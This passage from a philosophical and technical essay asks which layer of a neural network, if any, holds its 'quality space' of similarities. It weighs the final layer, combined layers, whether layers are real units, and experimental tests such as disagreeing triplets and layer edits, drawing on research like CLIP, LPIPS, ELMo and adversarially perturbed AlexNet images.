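I think this solution undermines the case for the final layer. Once the output probabilities determine distance, we can measure it without looking inside the network, or starting from any layer. Picozzi starts from earlier layers and calculates how much a small change there will alter the outputs. In 99 tests on 11 models, with changes made a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the network, the median ratio of the actual effect to the predicted one was 1.000. The final layer is then just the most convenient place to do the calculation. This position is close to the view that the whole system's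 discriminations fix the space, but it uses output probabilities in place of just noticeable differences.

### When the outputs are nearly the same

The theorem assumes that two models give identical probabilities, which separately trained models will almost never do. Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that nearly identical probabilities are not enough. For any limit on the KL divergence between two models, however small, some pairs within that limit have final layers that no linear map can bring close together.

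The construction starts with a model in which each label's weights point in a different direction and the activation for each input points mostly towards the right label. In a second model, the labels have swapped places and the activations have moved with them. Both models favour the right answers, but they have different labels next to each other. Making the output weights longer makes both models more confident, so almost all the probability goes to the right label and it hardly matters which wrong label is next to it. When Nielsen and colleagues raised the length from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the models' outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation between the final layers, which would be 1 for a perfect linear match, never rose above 0.001.

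Something similar can happen in ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained an image classifier whose final layer had two dimensions. In one run, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another, between cars and horses. The two networks had nearly equal losses on new pictures, 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between their final layers was 0.55. Their output probabilities were not especially close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so this example shows only that two networks can perform equally well while placing the same label next to different neighbours. Most final layers also have far more than two dimensions, which leaves more room for every label to be near the ones it resembles.

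Nearly equal scores do guarantee similar final layers. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, define the distance between two models as the typical difference between their lists of scores, after shifting each list to average zero:

d² = average over inputs of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²

They prove that the average canonical correlation between the final layers is at least

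1 − d² / (Mμ)

where μ is the variance of the first model's scores in the least variable of the M directions that matter. A small KL divergence gives a similar guarantee only if no output's probability ever falls below some floor τ. In that case d² can be at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million, and the guarantee is useless in practice.

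The experiments used student networks that learn to imitate a teacher. On an artificial task with seven labels, every student matched the teacher's accuracy of 99.9%. The average canonical correlation with the teacher's final layer was 0.999 for students that copied its scores, but 0.58 for students that copied its probabilities. In one example, the teacher placed the first label next to the second and the sixth. A student that copied scores kept this arrangement, but one that copied probabilities did not.

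On pictures of birds, the students that copied probabilities named the type of bird as well as the teacher did. But a linear classifier could hardly recover details such as crest colour from their final layers, though it could from the teacher's. Part of the gap may come from how well each kind of student learned, since the students that copied scores also ended up closer to the teacher's probabilities on both tasks.

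These results complicate the claim that the final layer is tied to what a model does. The outputs that determine the layer's structure include very improbable words, which the model almost never produces. The difference between a probability of one in a billion and one in a trillion helps determine how the layer arranges its inputs, but detecting that difference from the model's text alone would take an enormous number of samples.

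### Distinctions that the next output doesn't need

The final layer may also group stimuli mainly by what matters for the next output. If we ask a language model for the colour of a tomato and then of a fire engine, it should answer "red" to both, so the two final-layer activations can be very close even if the model represents tomatoes and fire engines differently elsewhere. If we ask whether a red patch and a blue patch are square, the activations for the two colours may also be close. This fits with findings that late layers increasingly represent the very next word, and that the representation of the word Opus 4.1 was told to think about had faded by its final layer.

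The information is rarely lost completely. Picozzi cites a proof that, under mild conditions, a standard transformer almost never maps two different prompts to exactly the same activation. Other researchers have reconstructed much of a prompt from the next-word probabilities alone. But a quality space depends on the size of differences, and a difference can survive yet be too small to affect which stimuli are neighbours.

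A defender could restrict the claim to prompts that ask about the quality in question. To find a model's colour space, we would ask it to name colours. This helps, but a confident answer can hide similarities if we measure distance by output probabilities. Take these invented figures:

| Patch | "red" | "orange" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Orange | 1.9% | 98% | 0.1% |
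| Blue | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

The Fisher–Rao distance is 2.59 from red to orange and 3.01 from red to blue, with a maximum of 3.14. Orange is therefore only slightly closer to red than blue is. As the model becomes more confident, all three distances approach the maximum. The final layer's plain distances can avoid this, but they have the rescaling problem.

Using many prompts would also bring back distinctions that any one prompt hides. The quality space would then come from a collection of final-layer activations, and the theorist would have to say which prompts to include and how much weight to give each.

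### Models trained to output similarity

The case for the final layer is stronger for some models that match pictures with text. CLIP, for example, has one network for images and another for captions. Each network ends with a vector scaled to length 1. The model's output for an image and a caption is the dot product of their vectors, multiplied by a constant. Because the vectors have length 1, their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, so the output measures the similarity between final layers. Training raises this output for pictures with their own captions and lowers it for pictures with other captions.

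Fixing the lengths also removes most of the freedom to stretch the space. Suppose two such models give the same cosine for every image and caption. By the same steps as in Roeder and colleagues' proof, the image activations satisfy h = Ah′ if the captions are varied enough. Since h and h′ both have length 1,

h′ᵀ(AᵀA − I)h′ = 0

for every image, where I is the table that leaves every vector unchanged. If the images are varied enough too, this can hold only when AᵀA = I, which means that A is a rotation or a reflection. Neither changes any distance, so the model's outputs fix the distances between images as well. For a final layer of 768 numbers, "varied enough" means at least 295,296 suitable images, which is a small number compared with the collections that such models train on.

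Many language models also scale the stream to a fixed length near the end, but the learned multipliers that follow make it possible to stretch it again. A defender of this view could measure the activation just before the multipliers, where the same argument would apply. They would then need a reason to choose that point over the one just after it, since the outputs are equally consistent with both.

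Experimental evidence also favours the final layer in these models. Herbst and colleagues measured the neighbour overlap between pictures and their captions, and compared the final layers' score with the highest score for any pair of layers, one for images and one for text. Across three models (CLIP, SigLIP 2 and Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B) and three collections of pictures, the final layers scored at or near the highest. The largest difference was 0.016, for SigLIP 2 on the COCO collection, where the final layers scored 0.285 and the best pair 0.301. No other difference exceeded 0.006. Choosing the best of many pairs slightly inflates the higher figure, so the real differences may be smaller.

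When Herbst and colleagues compared separately trained models, by contrast, the final layers never scored highest and sometimes scored far below the best layers. This suggests that training the final layers to agree puts the best match there. It doesn't make the match especially close, though, since some pairs of separately trained models scored higher at their best layers than CLIP or SigLIP 2 did.

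Even in these models, training directly rewards similarity only between pictures and captions, so two pictures end up close together largely because the same captions suit them. If captions seldom mention a car's exact shade, pictures of two cars in slightly different reds may be almost identical in the final layer, even though people can tell the shades apart.

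## The view that several layers count together, or that none is privileged

An earlier layer may separate two reds that nearly coincide at the final layer, but a quality space built from that layer alone would lack the grouping by meaning that later layers add. A theorist can avoid this choice by building the space from several layers at once. *Vertical Fusion* (2026) argues that useful features lie throughout the depth of image transformers, which limits any method that picks a single "optimal" layer. Like most work on combining layers, this argument is about performance on tasks, so applying it to quality spaces extends it beyond its original subject.

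### Joining layers end to end

The simplest way to combine layers is to join their activations, so that two lists of a thousand numbers become one list of two thousand. The squared distance between two stimuli in the joined list is the sum of their squared distances at the separate layers:

D² = d₁² + d₂² + … + d_L²

In the toy network of apples and balls, two pictures that differ only in colour are 3, 2 and 1 apart at the three layers, and two that differ only in kind are 1, 2 and 3 apart. The squares sum to 14 in both cases, so each pair is √14 apart when the three layers are counted together. The red apple is then as near to the red ball as it is to the green apple.

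Vectors often grow with depth in a residual stream. Multiplying the vectors in the three layers by 1, 2 and 4 to model this growth makes the squared distance 1 + 16 + 144 = 161 for kind and 9 + 16 + 16 = 41 for colour. The distances are √161 (about 12.7) and √41 (about 6.4), so the green apple is now about half as far from the red apple as the red ball is. Multiplying by 4, 2 and 1 instead would reverse the result. In both cases every layer orders the pictures exactly as before, so the result depends only on the relative scale of the layers.

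One remedy is to divide each layer's squared distances by their total, which restores the tie whatever the scales. A well-known measure of how alike two pictures look uses a related remedy. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. It runs both pictures through an image network, such as the classifier VGG, and takes the activations at several layers. At each position in the picture, it rescales a layer's list of numbers to length 1, so that layers with longer vectors don't dominate. The distance is then

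d = Σ_l average over positions of ‖w_l ⊙ (y_l − y′_l)‖²

Here y_l and y′_l are the rescaled lists for the two pictures at layer l, w_l is a list of weights, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The formula gives a squared distance between the two pictures' lists, joined across layers, with a weight for each entry. For five layers of VGG, Zhang and colleagues fitted 1,472 weights to people's judgments about which of two distorted patches was closer to an original.

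With every weight set to 1, distances from three networks matched people's judgments 67% to 69% of the time. Older formulas that don't use a neural network scored 63% to 64%, and people agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. Fitting the weights added only 0.3 to 1.5 points on the outputs of real image-processing programs. The combined layers therefore matched human judgments fairly well without tuning, but beating the older formulas doesn't show that five layers are better than one.

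Zhang and colleagues also asked people whether two briefly shown patches were the same or different, which is closer to a test of just noticeable differences. Distance measures that did well on this test also did well on the similarity judgments, with a correlation of 0.93. The two ways of measuring a human quality space therefore seem to support much the same distance measures, at least for small patches.

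### Adding layers with weights

Another option is to add the layers' activations together, giving each layer a weight. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, did this in ELMo, an early method for turning words in context into lists of numbers. Their language model had three layers of activations for each word, h₀, h₁ and h₂, and ELMo combined them as

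v = γ(s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂)

The weights s are positive and add up to 1, and γ scales the result. Training set the weights separately for each task. Peters and colleagues found that putting the layers on a common scale first sometimes helped.

Adding layers requires stronger assumptions than joining them. The layers must have the same number of units, and a given unit must stand for roughly the same thing at each layer, or differences can cancel. If one layer held (c, k) and another held (−c, k), where c encodes colour, their sum would be (0, 2k). The sum would lose colour even though both layers encode it, while the joined list would keep it.

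In the toy network, no terms cancel when the layers are added. Any non-negative weights that add up to 1 give a combination of the form (ac, (4 − a)k), where a lies between 1 and 3. Equal weights give a = 2, which is the second layer. Other weights can reproduce the first layer, the third or anything in between, so adding the layers doesn't determine a quality space unless the weights are also specified.

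In a residual network, equal weights also favor early contributions. *XAttnRes* (2026) notes that the final layer is already a sum in which every block's output has a fixed weight of one. Adding the earlier layers to it counts the early contributions again. In the toy network, the sum of the three layers contains the first layer three times, the first block's addition twice and the second block's addition once.

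ELMo's results suggest that combining layers helps a little. On a question-answering test, the last layer alone scored 84.7, a plain average of all three layers scored 85.0, and an average with fitted weights scored 85.2. On two other tests, the fitted weights also beat the last layer by less than a point. The middle layer was slightly better than the last at identifying parts of speech (97.3% against 96.8%), but the last was better at identifying which sense of a word was in use (69.0 against 67.4). Peters and colleagues identified word senses by finding the nearest neighbour, so the word-sense scores depend directly on distances.

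The fitted weights also depended on where Peters and colleagues added the combined vector to a second network, which performed the task. When they added it at the start, training favoured the language model's middle layer, very strongly in two of the tasks. When they added it near the end, the weights were almost equal. The same language model therefore had no single best combination of layers.

Researchers still combine the layers of newer language models. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) lists several recent methods that combine layers to turn a text into one vector. Some of these methods weight the layers differently for different texts.

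### Who or what sets the weights

LPIPS fits its layer weights to human judgments, so the weights depend on the task the judges performed. Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026), in *CLPIPS*, left the network inside LPIPS unchanged and refitted only the weights that combine its layers. Twenty people had used an image generator to recreate target pictures, then ranked their attempts by similarity to the target. Refitting raised the rank correlation with those rankings from 0.432 to 0.524.

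Fitting the weights to different judgments can thus give a noticeably different space from the same activations. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly test the new weights on unseen images, so part of the gain may be specific to the images they used. They also fitted one set of weights to everybody, although some people may care more about colour and others about shape.

Even one person may need several sets of weights. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) collected about a million judgments on some 24,000 triplets of generated pictures. People picked the odd one out in each triplet by a stated aspect, such as colour, pose or lighting. Two people agreed 67.5% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. LPIPS, whose result is the same whatever the aspect, agreed with people 46.2% of the time.

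Wang and colleagues then trained a vision-language model on these judgments and came within 2.8 points of the human figure. They tried comparing the two pictures' final activations, comparing activations at several layers as LPIPS does, and processing both pictures together from the start. Processing them together worked slightly better than the other two methods, and comparing several layers had no clear advantage. Training changed the network in each case, so the results are little evidence about its layers before training. But they don't support the idea that matching human judgments well requires several layers.

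The weights can also vary from stimulus to stimulus. *OmniFusion* (2025) describes a translation system that combines the first, middle and last layers with weights calculated separately for each token. Suppose the toy network's layers were weighted in a similar way, so that only the first layer counted for apples and only the third for balls. Apples would lie at (3c, 0) and balls at (c, 3). Two apples of different colours would be 3 apart and two balls only 1 apart, so colour would count three times as much for apples as for balls. No fixed set of layer weights could produce that space.

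A theorist might prefer weights that belong to the network, such as the weight that later processing gives to each layer's similarities. These weights are hard to work out in an ordinary transformer. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that features from layer 3 are still in the residual stream at layer 30, but layer 30 can't read layer 3's output separately from everything else added to the stream.

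A recent design from the developers of the Kimi models, called attention residuals, makes the weights explicit. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula for the input to layer l:

a_l = Σ_i α_{l,i} v_i

Here v₀ is the network's input vector for a token, and each later v_i is the output of layer i. The weights α are positive and add up to 1. They depend on a vector learned for layer l and on the vectors v_i. Because each layer's input is a weighted average, its length doesn't build up with depth as the residual stream's does.

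In such a network, a researcher could take the weights from the network instead of inventing them. But each layer has its own weights, so a network with 60 layers has 60 ways of combining the outputs of earlier layers, and the weights also vary with the token. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* gives each layer several sets of weights. The researcher would still have to decide which layer's weights count.

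### The path through depth

Shuffling the layers in a joined list would not change any of the distances. A theorist who thinks the order of the layers matters can instead treat the whole path through the network as the object.

*Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) develops the mathematics for one version of this idea. The paper treats each layer's whole arrangement of stimuli as a single point, so that a network's layers form a path, and measures the length and direction of each step. In networks trained on small colour photographs, wide and deep designs took steps of different sizes and in different directions. The path describes how a network transforms stimuli in general, but a quality space must specify how alike two particular stimuli are.

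One can follow each stimulus separately from layer to layer. In the toy network, the red apple stays at (0, 0) at all three layers. The green apple moves towards it, from (3, 0) to (2, 0) to (1, 0), and the red ball moves away, from (0, 1) to (0, 2) to (0, 3). The joined distances don't show this difference. But comparing whole paths still requires a rule, and the obvious one, adding up the squared distances layer by layer, amounts to using the joined list again.

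A more cautious rule would count one stimulus as more similar than another only if it is nearer at every layer. By this rule, the green ball is least similar to the red apple, but the rule does not rank the red ball against the green apple.

That gap may be a merit. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more similar to a red square or to a blue circle, and suggest that we can hold several senses of similarity in mind at once. However, the cautious rule will leave more comparisons unsettled as a network gets deeper, since it settles a comparison only when every layer agrees. It might settle very little in a network that groups pictures by background colour in its early layers and by category in its later ones.

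### A separate space for each kind of similarity

People can answer the question about the circles once they know whether to go by colour or shape. This suggests separate colour and shape spaces, perhaps in different layers, instead of a single space in which colour has to be weighed against shape.

Brain research offers some support for this view. Cichy, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2019), in *The spatiotemporal neural dynamics underlying perceived similarity for real-world objects*, used 118 photographs of everyday objects. Separate groups of people, 127 in all, arranged the photographs on a screen by shape, function, colour, background or general similarity. The arrangements by colour and by shape were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.024. Fifteen other people looked at the photographs while scanners recorded where and when their brains were active.

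At first, all five kinds of similarity matched brain activity best in roughly the same place, the later part of the pathway for recognising objects. But the kinds overlap, since objects with the same function often have similar shapes, so Cichy and colleagues looked for what each kind could explain that the other four could not. Colour then matched best at an earlier stage of the pathway, near the back of the brain, while shape still matched best at the later stage. The match with colour also peaked earlier, 86 milliseconds after a picture appeared, compared with 188 milliseconds for shape.

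The separation was only partial. Background and general similarity overlapped with shape, and function had no region of its own once the other kinds were removed. Judgments of function were the closest to judgments of general similarity, so removing general similarity may have removed much of function too. A later study, *Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities*, adds another kind of similarity with its own location. Fine differences between members of one category best matched activity in these two areas, which are even further along the pathway, and the match extended to differences between individual observers.

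Fleming and Shea give a reason from experience for keeping the spaces separate. Two things can be alike in colour and alike in size, but we may not experience any similarity between one thing's colour and another's size. They suggest testing this by checking whether people's comparisons across categories are consistent. If the comparisons are inconsistent, the categories probably don't share a space. People can make some comparisons across categories, such as between sounds and shapes, so the test would have to distinguish experienced similarity from a clever association.

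Applied to networks, this view makes the choice of layer easier but doesn't remove it. In the toy network, the first layer looks like the colour layer, but it puts the red apple and the red ball 1 apart, and a pure colour space should put them at the same point. To get a pure colour space, we have to ignore the coordinate for kind, and then all three layers give the same one, apart from its scale. Real networks can distort the arrangement of colours from layer to layer, so each kind of similarity might still need its own layer. But the layers would no longer give different results merely because colour has a different weight in each, relative to something else.

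The view also needs a limit on the number of kinds. Wang and colleagues let any short description count as an aspect, and giving each aspect its own quality space would produce far too many spaces. Some aspects are also hard to isolate. When they told their trained model to compare only the number of objects, it rated a picture of two ducks as more similar to other pairs of ducks than to pairs of other things.

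### Is a layer a real unit?

So far, this way of building a quality space has taken the list of layers for granted. Yet an engineer can change that list without changing anything a network does. The simplest way is to insert a block that adds zero:

x_{l+1} = x_l + 0

Suppose we add a copy of the toy network's third layer, which leaves every output the same, and join all four layers. The squared distance for colour rises from 14 to 15, and the squared distance for kind rises from 14 to 23. The green apple and the red ball were equally far from the red apple, but now the green apple is nearer. Dividing by each layer's total doesn't prevent this, because the copy gets a full share of its own.

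It's hard to believe that a block that does nothing could change how similar two qualities are. Any view that counts positions has the same trouble. Adding 40 empty blocks to the end of an 80-layer model would put the old layer 40 a third of the way through instead of halfway. Other rules don't have this problem. The layer that best matches human judgments would tie with its copy, the final layer would have the same arrangement as before, and the cautious rule about paths would give the same verdicts.

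Engineers can also take layers out. In the toy network, a single block that adds (−2c, 2k) would turn the first layer directly into the third. The middle layer would no longer exist, and the output would be the same.

The same is roughly true of trained language models. If a block adds little to the stream, the next block receives nearly the same vector without it. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for runs of layers whose input and output pointed in almost the same direction, removed them, and repaired the damage with a little further training. In some models, they could remove up to half of the layers with little loss on question-answering tests.

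That result is weaker than the exact cases. The shortened models needed repair, and similar test scores don't guarantee similar outputs, let alone similar distances between stimuli. The method also removes layers that barely change the direction of the vectors, so the result is better evidence that some neighbouring layers are near-duplicates than that layers in general are dispensable.

Looped models raise a different problem because they use the same block many times. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters and eight distinct layers. Two layers process the input, four form a core that runs repeatedly, and two produce the output. With 32 passes through the core, the model has an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

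If a layer is a set of weights, this model has eight layers, and each of the four in the core has 32 similarity structures, one for each pass. If a layer is a step in the computation, the model has 132, and that number changes with the number of passes the user requests. A theorist could use the state on which the loop settles, since further passes would not change the distances. But if the loop keeps circling instead of settling, the similarities may keep changing too, and stopping after 30 passes could give a different quality space from stopping after 32.

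### Whether any fact selects a layer

Some would conclude that no fact determines which layer holds a network's quality space. They assume that two networks have the same qualities if they differ only in how their computation is divided into layers. If a rule for choosing a layer gives two such networks different quality spaces, its result depends on how an engineer chose to divide the computation. If this is true of every rule, then no rule is correct.

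The starting claim is very plausible for a block that adds zero. It is less plausible when an engineer merges two blocks into one, because the merge removes an intermediate state. Someone who thinks that qualities depend on a system's internal states could say that the original toy network had a quality space at its second layer and the shortened one doesn't. The two networks would then differ in their qualities despite having identical outputs, and only a theorist who ties qualities entirely to behaviour has to reject that. Some rules give the same space when we insert blocks that add zero, so those cases don't show that every rule fails.

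A different reply is that the broad stages of a network are real even though the exact boundaries between layers can be arbitrary. In ResNet152, a photograph's neighbours change so much near the end of the network that the difference between the stages before and after is very unlikely to be an artefact of how the layers are numbered.

We could put this reply into practice by treating adjacent layers as one stage when they share most of their nearest neighbours, and counting each stage once. An empty block would not count as a separate stage, because its output copies the previous layer and so has all the same nearest neighbours. In the toy network with its extra layer, the last two layers would merge and the joined distances would return to √14.

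The procedure works well only when the changes are concentrated in a few places. Suppose each layer shares 95% of its neighbours with the next. Every adjacent pair would pass a 90% test, so the whole network would count as one stage. But if the losses were independent, only about 13% of the original neighbours would remain after 40 steps. The smooth change that Mahaut and Baroni found in two image transformers may be of this kind. Widely separated layers in such a network could still differ substantially, but we'd have to decide for ourselves how many stages to count and where to divide them.

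Finding clear stages in a network doesn't settle which of them, if any, is its quality space. If an early stage groups pictures by colour and a late one groups them by category, there are two candidates instead of a hundred, but a theory still has to choose one, combine them or accept both. Accepting both is consistent if they order different qualities, as separate spaces for colour and shape may do in people. It is much harder if they order the same qualities differently, as the toy network's first and third layers do. On a theory like Rosenthal's, the red apple would then have a different quality in each space, and a theorist would have to say that the network has both qualities at once or that it has no definite quality.

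## Experiments on which these views give different answers

Researchers could test most of these views with similarity judgments. They could find stimuli that are arranged differently in different layers of a network, and check which layer's arrangement matches the network's judgments. They could also change the arrangement at a single layer and check whether the judgments change with it.

### Where the views part

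Some of the views hold that behaviour fixes the quality space, and others that internal structure does. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that a hidden layer's similarity structure can vary while the network computes exactly the same function, for instance when the layer contains extra copies of a unit.

Suppose we rebuild the toy network of apples and balls so that each layer computes the next one directly, with no residual stream, and give its first layer ten copies of the unit for kind. If the next layer gives each copy a tenth of the original weight, nothing after the first layer changes. But in the first layer the red ball is now √10, or about 3.16, from the red apple, while the green apple is still 3 away, so the red apple's nearest neighbour is now the green apple instead of the red ball. On Rosenthal's view,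 extended to networks, both versions have the same quality space, but a theorist who reads the space off the first layer has to say that their spaces differ. No test of behaviour can decide between these views, because the two versions behave identically.

The views also differ on a layer that matches the system's judgments but doesn't affect them. Someone who thinks the best-matching layer holds the quality space would still count the match in that layer's favour, but Paßler and Doerig would not.

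The views also give different answers about similarities that don't affect the output. In the toy network, colour affects distances at every layer but never affects the output, and some theorists would say that colour still makes a difference to the qualities.

The table gives a prediction for each view. Few proponents of these views have said what they would expect of a network, so most of the predictions are extrapolated from the views. All the predictions depend on the assumption that a system's judgments reflect its qualities, if it has any.

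| View | Stimuli on which layers disagree | Changing the similarities at one layer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole system's discriminations fix the space | Any layer may agree most often, which is only a clue to where the qualities are | The space changes only if the system's discriminations change |
| Best match | The right layer agrees most often with the judgments | Judgments should follow changes at that layer, or its match was probably inherited |
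| Middle layers | A middle layer agrees most often | Judgments follow changes in the middle more closely than changes elsewhere |
| Use by later processing | The right layer agrees if we weight its distances as its read-out does | Judgments follow changes in the similarities that the read-out uses, and no others |
| Higher-order state | The relevant layer agrees with reports of how things appear | Those reports follow changes at that layer, even if the system can still tell the stimuli apart |
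| Final layer | The final layer agrees most often | An earlier change matters only if it alters the final layer |
| Several layers together | A combination agrees more often than any one layer | Changes at several layers each shift some of the judgments |
| No privileged layer | The winner varies with the question, or with how we divide the network into layers | Changes at many layers have effects, and none stands out |

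### Triplets on which the layers disagree

A convenient test uses triplets. The researcher presents three stimuli, has the system pick the two most alike, and finds which two are closest together at each layer.

Among the red apple, the green apple and the red ball, the closest pair at the toy network's first layer is the red apple and the red ball. At the third layer it is the two apples, and at the second layer these pairs tie. Since the network can't answer questions, its output scores can again stand in for judgments, and they put the two apples 0 apart. Any three of the four pictures give the same pattern, because they always include one pair that differs only in colour and one that differs only in kind. The third layer therefore agrees with the output on all four triplets, and the first layer agrees with it on none.

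A triplet of the red apple, the green ball and a new, slightly orange apple (c = 0.1) can't favour one layer over another, because the two apples are the closest pair at every layer. The system's choice will either match every layer's prediction or show that all of them are wrong.

In general, the difference between two layers' scores is

(a − b) / T

where T is the number of triplets, a is the number on which the system agrees with only the first of the two layers, and b is the number on which it agrees with only the second. Suppose two layers pick different pairs on 50 of 1,000 random triplets, and the system sides with one layer on 40 of these and with the other on 10. Their overall scores differ by only 3 percentage points, say 80% against 77%, although the system clearly favours one of them. A researcher who chose 1,000 disagreeing triplets instead would get about 800 against 200 if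 the same preference held.

Experimenters should choose the triplets using only the activations, before anyone looks at the system's answers. It also makes sense to leave out near-ties, where a tiny difference in distance determines which pair is closest in a layer. For a language model, the activations should come from the prompt that asks the question, since a word's activation depends on its context.

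Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, used a similar design to compare whole networks with people. The six networks had the same architecture but were trained on different tasks, such as identifying faces or reconstructing them. The 864 participants ranked pairs of faces by how different they looked. On random pairs of computer-generated faces seen from the front, no two networks differed significantly in how well they predicted the rankings. On pairs chosen to make the networks' predictions differ, two networks did significantly worse than the other four.

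The chosen pairs distinguished layers of different networks, but some layers of the same network, mostly those at similar depths, still gave similar predictions. Guo and colleagues were not trying to separate those layers. Even so, there may be few natural stimuli for which neighbouring layers of a residual stream give different predictions, and the experiment would then identify a range of layers rather than a single layer.

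Schiekiera and colleagues have come closest to running the test on a network's own judgments. They gave eight language models a noun and 16 others, and asked for the two most related to it. Each model did 313 trials per noun, enough to compare it with all 4,999 other nouns. Similarities calculated from these choices fitted the models' activations substantially better than similarities from free association did. But they compared layers on randomly sampled pairs of words, and did not look for cases where the layers would disagree. Linhardt and colleagues did use triplets, but they compared layers and answers with people's choices, not with each other.

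### Adversarial images in AlexNet

An early study used stimuli for which looking alike and getting the same label come apart. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2018), in *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks*, started with 40 photographs from 40 categories. AlexNet, an image classifier with eight layers, labelled each of them correctly with more than 99% confidence. They then made two altered images for each photograph:

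- An "adversarial noise" image began as the average of a large collection of photographs. The researchers adjusted its pixels until AlexNet gave it the original photograph's label with 99% confidence. To people it looks like meaningless noise.
- An "adversarial interference" image began as the photograph itself. The researchers adjusted it until AlexNet gave it a wrong label with more than 99% confidence. To people it still looks like the photograph.

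If AlexNet's layers arranged images according to the labels it gives them, some late layer should arrange the noise images much as it arranges the photographs. At each layer, Zhang and colleagues made a dissimilarity matrix for each of the three sets of 40 images, then correlated the photographs' matrix with each of the other two.

The correlation with the interference images fell with depth, while the correlation with the noise images was no better than chance in the first two layers and then rose. The correlation with the interference images was significantly higher in layers 1 to 6, but the difference was not significant at layer 7 (p = 0.375). The correlation with the noise images was higher only at layer 8, the output.

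Layer 7 is AlexNet's final layer in the sense used so far, so the result counts against reading the network's classifications off plain distances at any layer before the output, including layer 7. The result is consistent with the point that output weights can make some differences in the final layer matter far more than others.

This evidence is indirect, because the correlations do not measure how close a photograph is to its own noise image. If every noise image's activation were its photograph's activation plus the same large vector, the two matrices would be identical, though each photograph would be far from its noise image. The output result also has a weakness if layer 8's activations are the label probabilities. Images given different labels with 99% confidence are then all almost equally far apart, so the ranking of those distances depends on the small probabilities left over. Giving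 two images the same label also isn't the same as judging them similar. Disagreeing triplets would avoid this last problem in a model that can answer questions.

### Changing the similarities at one layer

A layer could still match a system's judgments only because it inherits its structure from another layer. The second experiment tests for this by replacing the activations at one layer and running the remaining layers as usual.

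The toy network shows why it isn't enough to ask whether the judgments change. In its original residual form, let the first block turn (x, y) into (2x/3, 2y) and the second turn (x, y) into (x/2, 3y/2), which gives the three layers we have been using. Each of these edits to the first layer makes the green apple the red apple's nearest neighbour there, in place of the red ball:

| Edit to the first layer | Effect on the output | Most alike by output, among the red apple, green apple and red ball |
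|---|---|---|
| Shrink colour to a quarter, giving (0.75c, k) | none | the two apples, as before |
| Stretch kind fourfold, giving (3c, 4k) | differences in score become four times as large | the two apples, as before |
| Swap the activations of the green apple and the red ball | these two pictures exchange scores | the red apple and the red ball |

The first two edits produce the same similarity structure apart from overall scale, since every distance after the second is four times the corresponding distance after the first. But only the second affects the output. Whether an edit affects the output depends on which differences it changes, and a dissimilarity matrix doesn't record that.

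The swap moves the green apple closer to the red apple at the first layer, but it changes the judgment in the opposite direction, so that the red ball is now judged more like the red apple. If a layer's plain distances explain the judgments, the judgments must move in the same direction as the distances. A researcher would need to try several different edits to establish that they do.

### Experiments that alter a layer

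In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) show how precisely researchers can now make such edits. They gave 12 pretrained image networks pictures of black and white dots, varying the number of dots and the proportion that were white. At one layer of each network, they found one set of directions in which activations varied with number and another in which they varied with proportion. They then changed the angle between the two sets by up to 15°, leaving the overlap between different stimuli's activations almost unchanged.

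A separate edit changed the overlap without moving the average activation for any combination of number and proportion:

x′ = x + (a − 1) QQᵀ(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation for the combination, and QQᵀ keeps only the part of the difference in the directions for number and proportion. Setting a to 4 quadruples the spread of the activations around their average in those directions, and setting it to 0.25 reduces the spread to a quarter.

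More overlap made number and proportion harder to recover. Changing the angle hardly affected recovery, but at larger angles, removing the directions for one quantity impaired recovery of the other less. Two arrangements can therefore allow equally good recovery but differ in how separately they hold the two quantities. However, Cho and colleagues recovered the quantities with added linear decoders, which they refitted after each edit. The networks themselves made no judgments, so the results can't show which similarities the networks use.

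*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) describes a design close to the second experiment. The researchers gave models the same images with different instructions, and the instruction to count made the distances between the images' activations follow the number of objects. At each layer, they transformed the activations from one prompt towards the arrangement under another, ran the remaining layers, and tested the model on the second prompt's task. More flexible transformations reproduced the target arrangement better, but they can also change much more than those distances, so it would be hard to attribute a change in the model's answers to the distances alone.

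Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, compared match and use more directly. In six language models, the activations for 9 and 10 were 1.4 to 2.3 times as far apart as those for other neighbouring numbers, apparently because 10 has an extra digit. This gap was clearest in the middle and later layers. In Llama 3 8B, Cacioli then added a vector that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers and asked the model which of two numbers was larger. Confidence, the gap between the two answers' output scores, was normally about 8. It changed by these amounts:

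| Layer | Change from the category vector | Change from random vectors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 | 70 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 | 44 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 11 |
| 23, near the best match | 0.058 | 0.002 | 34 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 12 |

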